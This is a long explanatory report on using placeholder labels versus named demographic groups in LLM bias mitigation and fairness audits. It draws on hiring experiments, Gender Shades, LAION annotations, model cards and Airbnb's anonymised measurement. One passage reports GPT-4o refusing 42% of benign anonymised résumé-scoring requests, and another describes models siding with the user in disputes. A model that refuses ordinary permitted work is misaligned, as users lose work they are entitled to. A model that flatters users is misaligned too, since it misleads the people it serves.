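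Asking LLaMA to reason step by step cut the difference between the two stereotype versions by 56% on average. Telling it to be unbiased had little consistent effect.

### Replacing names with placeholders

The most direct test of placeholders is a hiring study, *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026). Rozado gave 22 language models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. Each model then saw the same pair with the names swapped, so a model that ignored gender would have chosen women half the time. Across 30,690 decisions covering 70 professions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. Adding a line that stated each candidate's gender increased this preference.

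Rozado then replaced the names with "Candidate A" for men and "Candidate B" for women. Several models slightly preferred Candidate A. They were responding to the letter, although the result would have looked like a bias towards men. When he used each letter equally often for men and women, the models chose both genders equally.

This shows that a placeholder can introduce a small bias of its own, and "Gender 1" and "Gender 2" might do the same. A team could prevent this by regularly swapping the labels or assigning them at random. The order of the candidates also needs to be varied, since most models tended to choose whichever CV came first. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) found that order effects were mostly stronger than gender biases, and that models often chose the middle of three options.

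The equal result is unsurprising because the names were the only gender cues in the CVs. Once the names were removed, "male" and "female" existed only in Rozado's records, so the models had no gender information to discriminate on.

A Japanese experiment has the same limitation. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked five models to score 60 Japanese-style résumés from 1 to 10, using 12 pairs of male and female names. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average. Replacing every name with a tag meaning "private person" removed nearly all of the difference in the four models that the researchers could analyse, as it had to, because it made the male and female versions identical.

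The fifth model, GPT-4o, refused 42% of the requests that contained the tag. Hoffstedde and colleagues attribute the refusals to a conflict with the model's safety filter. A more ordinary placeholder, such as "Candidate A", might not cause refusals, but a team would need to check before relying on one.

The models in these studies favoured women, so hiding the names had the drawback of removing that advantage, as anonymous applications did in the Australian hiring experiment.

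### Telling a model to ignore the group

An instruction to ignore gender is simpler than replacing every name, but it did not significantly reduce the preference for women in the Japanese experiment.

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's gender and race. They also gave the models each decision with this information removed. They then measured the difference in the log odds of a "yes", where 0 means the model was equally likely to say "yes" with and without the information.

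| What GPT-4.1 received | Average distance from its blinded answer |
|---|---|
| Race and gender, with no instruction | 3.85 |
| An instruction to ignore them | 4.64 |
| A request to answer as if it didn't know them | 9.24 |
| A masked copy of the text, after the original | 7.25 |

The instructions reduced some average differences between groups, but they moved individual decisions further from what the model would have decided without the information. The masked copy didn't help, because the original was still in the conversation. The same problem would probably arise if a prompt used "Gender 1" throughout but included the key.

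The successful method was to send the masked text to a fresh copy of the model, which had never seen the original text, and return the copy's answer. Both models usually adopted that answer, and the group differences were no longer significant. But the models did not mask text reliably themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in a third of the texts it sent to its copy.

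Christian and Mazor also used placeholders to study flattery. In 60 disputes between a user and someone else, the fresh copy was given only randomly lettered names for the two sides, such as "Person D" and "Person Q". The original model had information showing which one was the user. GPT-4.1 accepted its copy's verdict 83% of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it didn't, so some bias came back once the user was identified.

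### When other cues remain

Real applications and messages usually contain more than one cue. In another experiment, *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026, for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank) had 20 models choose between a man and a woman for benefits such as a promotion or a mortgage. The models chose the woman 56.4% of the time when the documents stated each person's gender. When that line was removed but the names were kept, they chose her 54.1% of the time, so nearly two thirds of the preference above an even split remained.

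Removing the names as well may not hide a person's ethnicity or gender. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore. They then made 4,000 variants by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with four ethnic groups and two genders, keeping the qualifications the same. The language models they tested could identify both ethnicity and gender almost perfectly. The models could identify ethnicity from the listed languages alone, and inferred gender mainly from activities and hobbies.

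The 18 models also generally chose résumés with cues for Chinese and Caucasian men most often and those with cues for Malay and Indian women least often. When each résumé was compared with a version without the added details, the win rates of the best and worst groups differed by about 6.5 percentage points in a typical model. Some cues, such as a robotics club, might suggest a useful skill as well as a gender, but that can't explain the whole gap. When only the stated language differed, the Chinese version won most often in all four models that Tan and colleagues tested this way.

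The résumés contained deliberately stereotypical cues, so these results probably overstate how much an average anonymised résumé reveals. They still show that models can be biased when a résumé gives no name and states no demographic group. Adding a placeholder such as "Applicant 12" would not have hidden any of the cues the models were using.

Dialect can have a much larger effect than a name. Törnberg also tested the 19 models on pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English (AAE) and one in standard American English. The models labeled the AAE version professional 77 percentage points less often than the standard version, and its writer hireable 31 points less often. Black names had raised hireability by three points, so replacing the name on an AAE text could remove a small advantage and leave a large disadvantage.

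Hiding a group's name can even make decisions worse if the model can still work out who belongs to the group. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, presented 100 everyday dilemmas involving four people called A, B, C and D. In one condition, the prompt stated each person's gender and race or religion. In the other, the model had to work these out from a logic puzzle. The researchers compared the model's decisions in both conditions with its decisions when it had no information about the people's identities.

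When models had to solve a puzzle to learn someone's identity, learning it turned a decision against that person 4.4 percentage points more often than when the identity was stated. It changed a decision in the person's favour only 0.9 points more often. The models usually solved the puzzles, and the effect remained when the analysis included only correct solutions. Shafiei and colleagues conclude that explicit labels prompt models to behave as they would in a fairness test.

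But every group did worse with the puzzle, including men and White people, so the extra reasoning may have affected the decisions in some other way. Three of the 13 models in the main analysis also shifted the opposite way. If Shafiei and colleagues are right, a placeholder that a model can decode may be worse than a real name, because it removes the reminder to be fair while still letting the model identify the group.

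### Training with placeholders

All of these language-model experiments changed the prompts of models that were already trained. The placeholders also stood for individual people rather than groups, and no known study has trained a language model on data in which "Gender 1" replaces "women". Such a model would probably still learn any bias in the data. If most Gender 1 applicants in its training examples were rejected, it could learn to reject Gender 1 applicants. The placeholder might stop it from applying what it had learned about women from other text, unless the applications revealed the applicants' gender.

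Developers can also train a model to respond consistently while leaving the names in place. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) found that standard methods for improving a model's behaviour, such as reinforcement learning, raised the overall quality of its responses but widened the differences between demographic groups. The researchers instead trained models on pairs of prompts that differed only in demographic details, and based the reward on both responses. This narrowed the differences and preserved overall quality. The models still adapted their answers when the demographic details were relevant, which they could not have done if placeholders had hidden those details.

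## What can a bias audit find with placeholder labels, and what needs named groups?

A bias audit compares a system's errors or decisions across demographic groups, and an auditor can calculate the differences using placeholder labels. But deciding beforehand which groups to compare and what would count as harm, and explaining any differences afterwards, usually requires the groups' names.

### One audit with two sets of labels

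Suppose a hiring model screens 2,000 applicants, half of them women and half men. These invented results appear under both kinds of label.

| Placeholder | Name | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender 1 | men | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Gender 2 | women | 1,000 | 210 | 21% | 0.70 |

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, which here is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70. An auditor gets the same ratio whether she sees placeholders or group names. She can also calculate that the gap is nine percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 13, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The model would have to select 30 more people from Gender 2 to reach a ratio of 0.80, and 90 more to close the gap.

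An auditor can't tell from placeholder labels whether men or women are at a disadvantage. If the key matching labels to groups were reversed, every number would stay the same, but the model would be passing over men instead of women. The sign of the difference between the groups doesn't help either, because swapping the labels reverses it.

Some metrics avoid the sign altogether. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) measures the gap in favourable predictions as the highest group rate minus the lowest:

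gap = max(*r*) − min(*r*)

where *r* is the rate for each group. It also reports worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy for whichever group the system serves worst. Both work for any number of groups, and neither requires anyone to know who the groups are. A company could therefore apply a rule such as "no release if any impact ratio is below 0.80" entirely with placeholders.

Comparing audits over time is harder. Suppose next year's audit also gives a ratio of 0.70, but the team has since assigned new codes. Without the key linking codes to groups, a reader can't tell whether women were disadvantaged in both years, or women in one year and men in the next.

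### When two sites number the groups differently

Inconsistent codes can also hide a disparity. Suppose a company has two sites, and each selects 200 of 1,000 women and 300 of 1,000 men. Site A codes women as "Gender 1" and men as "Gender 2", and site B does the reverse. In the combined data, both labels have a selection rate of 25%.

| Data | Gender 1 | Gender 2 | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
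| Site A | 200 of 1,000 (women) | 300 of 1,000 (men) | 0.67 |
| Site B | 300 of 1,000 (men) | 200 of 1,000 (women) | 0.67 |
| Both sites, added up by code | 500 of 2,000 | 500 of 2,000 | 1.00 |

Each site has a serious gap, but the combined audit shows none. The correct totals show that the company selected 400 of 2,000 women and 600 of 2,000 men, a selection-rate ratio of 0.67.

A smaller mix-up does partial damage. If a fraction *s* of the records use the opposite codes, and the selection rates are the same everywhere, then

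measured gap = (1 − 2*s*) × true gap

If the group labels are reversed on a quarter of the records, the measured gap is cut in half. The rates appear to be 22.5% and 27.5%, and the impact ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.82. A company that requires a ratio of at least 0.80 would pass its own audit because of this clerical error.

Named labels make this mistake less likely, because "women" means much the same thing at both sites. With placeholders, whoever holds the keys has to translate every file into a common code before anyone combines them. Giving developers new codes for each file, as suggested earlier, limits the damage from a leak but produces files that shouldn't be combined without this translation. An auditor who calculated the ratio separately for each site would see that something was wrong, but might conclude that the two sites were biased in opposite directions.

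### Why one formula doesn't suit every group

An impact ratio has the same formula for gender, race, age and disability. In *Identities are not Interchangeable*, the computer scientist Angelina Wang (2025) argues that fairness researchers rely too much on such generality. They commonly write *A* for the protected attribute, mention race or gender as an example, and design a method to work for any *A*. Wang wants anyone who reuses a method for a different attribute to justify doing so, because discrimination varies in form from one attribute to another.

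One of her examples is *DecodingTrust* (2023), a set of tests for language models. Its stereotype test uses sentence templates with a gap for a group's name, and fills the gap with every group on its list. The templates come from stereotypes about particular groups, such as the claim that women should not work in science and technology. Putting "Asians" in that template produces a hostile sentence, but it isn't a stereotype of Asian people and may contradict one. A model that rejects the sentence is not rejecting a stereotype, so a score that includes many such sentences is hard to interpret.

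Placeholders would make this mistake very hard to notice. A developer checking the test can see that the sentence about Asians and science is odd, but "Group 7 should not work in science" looks no odder than the same sentence about Group 12.

Wang gives other cases where the right measurement depends on the group:

- **Age limits.** The main American law against age discrimination at work protects people over 40, but a popular test of language models compares people over 60 with everyone younger. "Age 1" and "Age 2" don't show where the line is.
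- **Expected numbers.** American Indians and Alaska Natives make up about 3% of the population of the United States, but about 22% in Alaska. If "Race 5" makes up 3% of a dataset, an auditor needs to know both the group and the place to judge whether that is too few.
- **People who fit no single category.** Counting a multiracial person in two racial groups can be informative. Counting a non-binary person as both a woman and a man could be harmful.

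Good documentation could supply some of this without naming the groups, for example by stating the age limit. What an auditor can find also depends heavily on how much the placeholder hides. An auditor who sees "Race 5" at least knows to look up local population figures, which isn't clear from "Attribute A, value 5".

Wang accepts that some measures, such as wage gaps, may work well for any group, and that unequal hiring is harmful whoever loses out. She also sees a practical benefit in general methods, since adding a label to an existing audit can draw attention to a group that researchers have neglected, such as disabled people. Her criticism therefore does little to undermine the hiring audit above, but it does undermine the stereotype test.

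Her paper relies on examples and has no experiment comparing named and unnamed groups. She warns that researchers who leave groups unnamed still think of the usual ones (Black and White, male and female) and miss harms particular to others. This fits the survey by Lima and colleagues, in which most participants thought of race when asked about unnamed marginalised groups.

Some audits need group names because they test how the name affects a model's answers. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) asks a language model to guess a characteristic of a group, once with the group's name and once without. If the model switches from an untypical answer to the stereotypical one when given the name, this counts as stereotyping. A placeholder could be used in the unnamed version, but the comparison would still require the real name in the other.

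### What Gender Shades found

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known audit of named groups and a good test of how much the names contributed to the findings. It examined three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into lighter and darker halves.

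The table shows how often each program was wrong.

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker skin | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter skin | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
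| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the photographs but at least 61% of each program's errors.

Face++ misclassified 16.5% of people with darker skin, but nearly all of those errors were on women, and it made almost no mistakes on darker-skinned men. Separate figures for gender and skin type would have hidden this pattern and suggested a problem with darker skin in general. A developer who saw only those figures might have spent time improving the program for darker-skinned men, whom it already classified well.

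Placeholder labels would have produced the same table. An auditor with one column for "Gender 1" and "Gender 2" and another for "Skin 1" and "Skin 2" could combine them and find one group with an error rate of 34.7%. A team that never combined the columns would have missed the problem even with named labels.

The group names mattered more in designing the audit than in calculating error rates. Buolamwini and Gebru chose skin type partly because default camera settings suit lighter skin, so they had reason to expect errors on darker skin. They preferred it to race because racial categories vary between countries and one category can include many skin tones. They then checked two existing collections of faces and found that 80% and 86% of the people in them had lighter skin. One collection of 500 people had only about 22 darker-skinned women. In a group that small, each mistake changes the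 error rate by more than four percentage points.

To build a better collection, they looked for countries with many women in parliament and populations at opposite ends of the skin-tone scale. If the groups had only been labeled "Gender 1, Skin 2" and so on, they would have needed the key to know which people to look for.

Knowing the groups also helped Buolamwini and Gebru test whether differences in image quality might have caused the errors, since the European photographs tended to have higher resolution than the African ones. They repeated the comparison using only South African politicians, whose photographs were of similar quality. The three programs still misclassified 24% to 36% of darker-skinned women and no more than 6% of any other group. The researchers don't conclude that skin colour alone was responsible, because darker skin may go together with face shapes or ways of presenting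 gender that were rare in the training data.

### Naming groups in 200 million pictures of people

Auditors now label far larger datasets, usually with software. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) studied a collection of some 400 million captioned internet images that developers use to train image models. Their software found people in the images and labeled about 200 million of them by perceived gender and perceived race or ethnicity, with an "unclear" option for both.

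To make the labels, the researchers first had three AI models label a sample of several million figures. They generally kept only the figures on which all three models agreed and used them to train a classifier, which then labelled the whole dataset.

Girrbach and colleagues looked for images whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime, and compared the people in them with the people in the dataset as a whole.

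| Perceived group | Share in crime-related images, compared with the whole dataset |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

An analyst who had only placeholder labels could have calculated all of this and reported that "Group 4" was about three times as common as expected. She would have learned that the dataset was badly skewed, but not that it repeats a familiar prejudice about people from the Middle East. The names also influenced what the researchers looked for. They chose crime words because earlier work had found that models sometimes put pictures of men into crime-related categories.

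The researchers also used software to find the topics most closely associated with each group, and these included Islam, Bollywood, Chinese culture and kabaddi, a sport popular in South Asia. Anyone reading such a list beside "Group 5" would quickly work out who was meant, even without the key.

Another part of the study needed consistent labels more than named ones. For each of more than 2,000 words for people, such as "sailor", Girrbach and colleagues calculated how often the word appeared with pictures of women rather than men. They compared this with the gender associations of models trained on LAION-400M or similar data. A straight-line relationship explained about 60–70% of the differences in gender bias between words. The analysis would work equally well with "Gender 1" and "Gender 2", provided that each code meant the same thing in the dataset and in the models' results. A mix-up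 like the one between the two hiring sites would have made the comparison invalid.

### What model cards ask for

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a short document, called a model card, with each model. The card describes the model's intended uses and gives results for each relevant group and for combinations of groups, with confidence intervals where possible. It also explains why the developers chose those groups, metrics and decision thresholds. For sensitive categories such as race and gender, the paper recommends labels that people chose for themselves or that the card clearly describes as perceived.

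A 1976 lawsuit illustrates why audits need to examine combinations of gender and race. Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The court reasoned that the company could not be discriminating because it hired women as secretaries and Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were White women and the factory workers were Black men. Separate figures for gender and race would have looked acceptable even though Black women had no chance of a job.

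A card with placeholders would be of little use to most readers. One of the paper's sample cards shows that a smile-detection program is wrong much more often when it classifies older men as smiling than when it classifies people in other groups as smiling. A company making an app for retired people could act on that result, but not if the card called the group "Age 2, Gender 1" without a key to the labels.

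The other sample card covers Perspective, the commercial toxicity tool. Its first version performed badly on sentences containing "lesbian", "gay" or "homosexual", and a later version did much better. The testers found this by inserting different identity words into the same sentences. Replacing those words with "Group 3" in the test sentences would have removed the cause of the errors, though the testers could still have used placeholders in the table of results.

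Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a model card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and they also suggest outside audits. A developer could leave out a group with embarrassing results, and placeholders would make the omission harder to notice.

### The costs of naming

Named labels can misdescribe people. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledge that their two categories, female and male, can't capture the complexities of gender or address transgender identities. Girrbach and colleagues' classifier sometimes assigned a gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden. Wang considers inferring gender from pictures especially harmful because it misgenders people based on how they look.

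A placeholder wouldn't correct these errors, though it might spare a transgender man from reading "female" next to his photograph.

Names can also make doubtful categories look more reliable than they are. Girrbach and colleagues admit that their list inconsistently mixes races such as "Black" with regional groups such as "Southeast Asian". They kept it to match earlier studies. When two people labelled 648 of the images, their agreement on race and ethnicity was only moderate (0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The classifier agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. A precise figure such as +206% therefore rests on judgements that people often dispute, and using placeholders would not change those judgements.

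Privacy is a stronger argument against naming groups. Wang notes that people in some countries can face persecution for their sexual orientation, so even collecting that label can put them at risk. Girrbach and colleagues release their gender and race labels only on request, to researchers who accept their terms. Replacing group names with codes and storing the key elsewhere would offer some protection if a file leaked, as long as nothing else in the file revealed the groups.

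The drawback of naming groups that is most relevant to placeholders is that a name can suggest an explanation for a gap before anyone has investigated it. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the best available evidence in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*. They gave a language model invented characters who differed in race, gender or politics, and asked it to make everyday choices for them. The model's choices differed significantly between groups in 506 situations. They then showed 500 American adults pairs of these gaps, with the groups named, and asked which gap in each pair more urgently needed a review for bias.

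In one situation, a stranger rang the doorbell, and the model had female characters set off an outdoor siren more often than male characters. Two participants saw the same figures and disagreed about them. One objected that the pattern made women look scared of anybody at the door. The other found it realistic, and said that it "definitely fits" that a woman would use the siren.

Alexander and colleagues analysed 451 written explanations from 88 participants. In 45 of them, people treated the model's choices as evidence of what real groups are like, even though the instructions made clear that the characters were simulated. People tended to dismiss a gap between groups if they found it believable, which happened in 28 explanations. Some judged believability by their own stereotypes. When the model had male characters call a child's caregiver more often than female characters did, one participant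 thought the numbers must be wrong because women are more attentive to children.

An auditor who reasoned like this might accept the hiring model's gap without investigating it, which placeholders could help to prevent.

But names also made people suspicious. In 40 explanations, participants flagged a gap because they recognised a stereotype in it, which they could not have done with placeholders. Hiding the names would therefore have removed a common reason to flag gaps as well as a common reason to excuse them. The study had no version with unnamed groups, so it can't show which effect is larger. The participants were members of the public comparing simulated choices, and professional auditors may be more careful.

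### Choosing the metric before seeing the result

An auditor might get some of the benefits of both placeholder labels and named groups by making her main decisions before she sees the group names. Some clinical researchers do something similar when they interpret coded results before learning which group received the treatment.

The choice of metric can determine which group a model appears to be biased against. In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) trained a model on an American survey of medical spending to predict how much health care people would use, then applied 12 fairness metrics to it. For race, four metrics indicated bias against white people and eight indicated bias against Black people, so someone who wanted to show either bias could have picked a metric that supported it.

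Placeholders would make this kind of selective reporting harder for an analyst who wants to favour a particular group, since she can't tell which metrics favour it if she sees only "Race 1" and "Race 2". But a company usually wants to show that its model isn't biased at all, and its analyst can do that by picking the metric with the smallest gap, whatever the groups are called. Meding and Hagendorff recommend that researchers choose the groups and metrics in advance, justify them, and ideally register the plan before collecting or analysing the data.

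Hiding the results would therefore be more useful than hiding the names. The psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter have called for wider use of "blind analysis", in which researchers work on altered data and don't learn their real results until the analysis is mostly complete (Stanford News, 2015). *Flexible Yet Fair*, a Bayesian Spectacles blog post about using the method in psychology, explains that the work has to be split between a data manager, who disguises the data, and an analyst, who plans how to examine them.

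For the hiring audit, this could work as follows:

1. The data manager shuffles the gender column, so that each applicant gets a random applicant's gender.
2. The analyst writes the program, chooses the metric, decides which records to exclude and sets the largest acceptable gap. The group sizes are real, but any gap she sees is due to chance.
3. She commits to publishing the outcome, whatever it is.
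4. The data manager restores the real column, and she runs the program once.

MacCoun and Perlmutter allow further analysis after this point but advise labelling it "post-blind". Christensen, a specialist in research transparency, quotes the passage containing this advice.

The shuffled column can keep the headings "woman" and "man" because its results don't yet describe actual women and men. The analyst can then follow Wang's advice and choose a metric that suits the group, such as an age limit of 40, or interviews for a group too small for statistics. With placeholders, she would have to make those choices without knowing which groups they affected.

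Planning ahead also limits the number of comparisons. In the medical data, one measure of the racial gap was 12.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval that just excluded zero. But the dataset had 134 attributes an analyst could have tested, and some would show a gap by chance. After Meding and Hagendorff corrected for this, the interval easily included zero. An analyst who commits in advance to testing three attributes needs a much smaller correction than one who tests all 134 and reports the most striking result.

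She could also test her metrics on invented groups, which is a reasonable way to learn how they behave. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) includes a collection of faces without demographic labels and divides it into stand-in groups to test whether different metrics lead to the same conclusion and how much the decision threshold matters. Wang warns, however, that findings from artificial groups, such as colour and black-and-white photographs, may not carry over to real groups, which have blurred boundaries and don't fit everyone.

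No known study has tested whether auditors who choose metrics blind produce fairer audits. Alexander and colleagues used blinding for a narrower task. Two researchers read each situation and tried to guess whether it was meant to test race, gender or politics. If both guessed correctly, the wording might have revealed the category, so they reviewed the situation together. They reviewed 40 for this reason and dropped 26.

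An auditor who hides the group names during an audit will usually have to reveal them at the end. The criteria in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) require an audit to identify the favoured and disfavoured groups in every demographic category, and to justify any impact ratio below 0.8. For the hiring model, the auditor would have to report that women are the disfavoured group and justify the ratio of 0.7 between their selection rate (21%) and men's (30%).

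## Can group names be kept from developers and still reach auditors?

A company can show its developers codes for groups and its auditors the groups' names if someone else holds the key that matches them. But the best-documented designs of this kind aim to protect privacy, and they don't necessarily stop a group's name from influencing developers. Laws also limit a company's choice of who sees group data. New York City requires employers to publish audits of hiring software that name the sex and race categories, and the European Union restricts who may handle data on ethnicity, religion or health.

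### A separate key holder

Suppose a company wants to audit the hiring model from the previous section, which selected 30% of men and 21% of women. It could divide the work like this:

1. A personnel team asks applicants for their gender on a form that developers never see, and files the answers under applicant numbers.
2. A key holder outside the development team tosses a coin to decide whether women will be "Gender 1" or "Gender 2".
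3. The developers build the model without gender data. They write down which metric they will use and the largest gap they will accept.
4. The key holder calculates the selection rates and sends the developers a table with coded names. They decide whether to release the model and record their reasons.
5. An auditor receives the model's decisions with the real group names, repeats the calculation and writes the report.
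6. The key holder tells the developers the names once their decision is on record, or earlier if they can't find the cause of a gap without them.

Each party could still learn something it isn't supposed to know.

| Party | What it sees | What it could still work out |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel team | Applicants' names and genders | Which gender does worse, if it also hears who was selected |
| Key holder | Genders, decisions and the key | Which gender does worse, before anyone else knows |
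| Developers | Applications and the coded table | The key, from the group sizes or the applications |
| Auditor | Decisions and named groups | Who some applicants are, if the records are detailed |

Developers get a table in step 4 because, if each applicant had a code beside their name, a developer who recognized one applicant could work out the whole key. SPIRIT describes the same risk in clinical trials. A developer could still sort the applications by first name, calculate the selection rate for names such as "Emma", and compare it with the table, so the arrangement works only if developers don't try to identify the groups. The key holder should also have no stake in the release, since a hint from that person would undo everyone else's precautions.

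Keeping group names from developers while letting auditors see them could serve two different aims. It could protect privacy, so that nobody can find out which group a particular person belongs to, or it could keep the people making decisions from knowing which group a result is about. A file with the entry "applicant 4817, woman" gives the applicant some privacy but still shows the analyst the applicant's gender. A table with the entry "Gender 2, 21%" hides which gender the figure describes, unless the analyst guesses the key.

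Confusingly, people use the word "placeholder" for both. Bogen (2024), in *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity*, a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology, describes pseudonymisation as replacing personal identifiers with placeholder information. Those placeholders stand for people, whereas "Gender 1" stands for a group. The guide lists eleven ways to handle demographic data:

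| Type | Options |
|---|---|
| Controls on data and systems | Pseudonymisation, limits on access, encryption, early deletion |
| Privacy-enhancing methods | Publishing only totals, adding random noise, computing on data that no party can read in full |
| Procedures | Letting people choose whether to share, internal review, separate teams, privacy impact assessments |

These are all ways to prevent misuse of the data, but they don't include blinding analysts to group names. Separate teams come closest, because a team that never receives group data can't react to it. Bogen recommends combining several options and avoiding methods that store sensitive information in a form that is easy to link to individuals.

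### How Airbnb measures booking gaps

The home-rental company Airbnb has published an unusually detailed design of this kind. Guests had reported that hosts turned them away because of their skin colour, and Airbnb wanted to measure how often hosts accepted guests of different perceived races. Basu, Berman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data*, explain how its anti-discrimination team does this without learning any particular guest's race:

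1. A data scientist counts each American guest's accepted and rejected booking requests.
2. Software blurs the counts until every guest has the same figures as several others. If each set of matching guests has at least *k* members, the data are "*k*-anonymous".
3. The software gives each guest a random number and discards the link to the guest's account. It puts the random numbers, first names and profile photos in a separate file, encrypted so that only an outside partner can open it.
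4. People working for the partner look at each name and photo and record a perceived race. They send back only the random numbers and the races.
5. Airbnb joins these races to the blurred counts. If all the guests in a matching set have the same perceived race, the software changes one of them at random.
6. The software removes the random numbers and deletes the files it exchanged with the partner. A data scientist then measures the gap, and the remaining data are automatically deleted after 30 days.

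The paper's own example has four guests and uses *k* = 2.

| Random number | Accepted | Rejected | Race from the partner | Race in the final file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 1 | 1.5 | white | white |
| 60 | 1 | 1.5 | white | black |
| 73 | 2 | 1 | white | white |
| 22 | 2 | 1 | black | black |

The first two guests actually had one and two rejections, so the software gave both the average. Without step 5, anyone who knew that a guest belonged to this pair would also know that the partner had labelled the guest white. After the change, the final file no longer makes the label certain, but it can still support a good guess. If four of five matching guests are white, someone who guesses "white" will usually be right. Basu and colleagues leave this weaker kind of leak to future work.

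The blurring makes the measurements a little less accurate. Basu and colleagues simulated experiments with 400,000 booking requests, in which a change to the website narrowed the gap by one percentage point. The average estimate was 0.97 points with *k* = 5 and 0.89 with *k* = 100. They chose *k* = 5, which raised the smallest effect they could reliably detect by up to 20%. They suggested running experiments for longer to compensate.

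Basu and colleagues also considered who could defeat the system. A dishonest member of Airbnb's team could rewrite the software to keep the link between accounts and random numbers, and would then learn the perceived race of everyone in the data. The researchers consider this unlikely but very harmful. They think it more likely that an employee of the partner would match profile photos to pictures elsewhere on the internet. But anyone who wants to target a few guests by race can just look at their profiles, so the design is mainly meant to prevent large-scale misuse.

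These measures protect privacy, but they don't stop group names from influencing the analysts' judgement, because the final file uses the labels "white" and "black". The simulations did use placeholders. They assigned invented guests to groups A, B and C, so the team could settle its method on this data before measuring any real racial gap. Basu and colleagues don't present this as blinding, but it is much like planning an analysis on data whose group column has been shuffled.

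Airbnb has tried to protect hosts' judgement from bias by hiding a guest's profile photo until the booking is confirmed. Before then, hosts still see the guest's first name, which is a strong cue to race in the United States.

Airbnb has since published results on the booking success rate, which is how often a guest who clicks "Reserve" gets the booking, including bookings that need no approval from the host. The 2021 figures came from a random sample of 750,000 requests, according to Fortune's *Airbnb discrimination study finds evidence of racial bias* (2022). The later figures are from Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024).

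| Perceived race | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Asian | 93.4% | 95.7% |
| Latino or Hispanic | 93.4% | 95.8% |
| Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |

The gap between Black and white guests narrowed from 2.7 percentage points in 2021 to 1.4 in 2023. The improvement looks smaller if we compare failure rates. Black guests' requests failed 1.46 times as often as white guests' in 2021 and 1.37 times as often in 2023. The impact ratio was 0.97 in 2021 and 0.99 in 2023, so a company that checked only for ratios below 0.80 would not have flagged the gap in either year.

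Airbnb credits the improvement to several changes, such as letting more guests book without a host's approval and making unanswered requests more prominent to hosts. It doesn't estimate how much each change contributed, and some of the improvement may have other causes. The changes didn't require anyone to know an individual guest's race. An analyst could probably have suggested them from a table of placeholder labels too, since they make booking easier for everybody.

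### Trusted third parties and "Blind Justice"

Airbnb's partner sees names and photos but not booking records. In 2017, Veale and Binns proposed a larger role for a highly trusted third party, which would hold the sensitive data that a company needs to make its model fairer. This protects people's privacy from the company. It could also keep group names from influencing the developers' judgement, if the third party reports its findings using codes for the groups.

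Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018), in *Blind Justice*, think that having a third party hold the sensitive data may work well in some cases. But hackers might break into the third party's systems, and the company has to hand over its model, which it may regard as a trade secret. They propose splitting the computation between two parties instead, so that no single party has to be trusted.

The two parties are the company and a regulator. Each applicant splits the sensitive value, such as 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, into two numbers, neither of which reveals the value on its own. The applicant picks a random number *r*, then sends *r* to the regulator and the value minus *r* to the company. The real system uses numbers up to 2⁶⁴, but the method also works with two-digit numbers if 100 is added to any negative result and the hundreds are dropped from any total.

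| Selected applicant | Value | Regulator receives | Company receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 37 | 64 |
| B | 0 | 82 | 18 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 96 |
| Total, last two digits | 2 | 24 | 78 |

Neither the company, with "64", nor the regulator, with "37", can tell from its own number whether A is a woman. But their totals for the three selected applicants add up to 102, or 2 without the hundreds, so they know that two of the three are women. This simplified example assumes both parties know who was selected. In the full system, the company also keeps its model secret, so the two run a longer protocol called secure multi-party computation, which gives them an agreed result while hiding every intermediate value.

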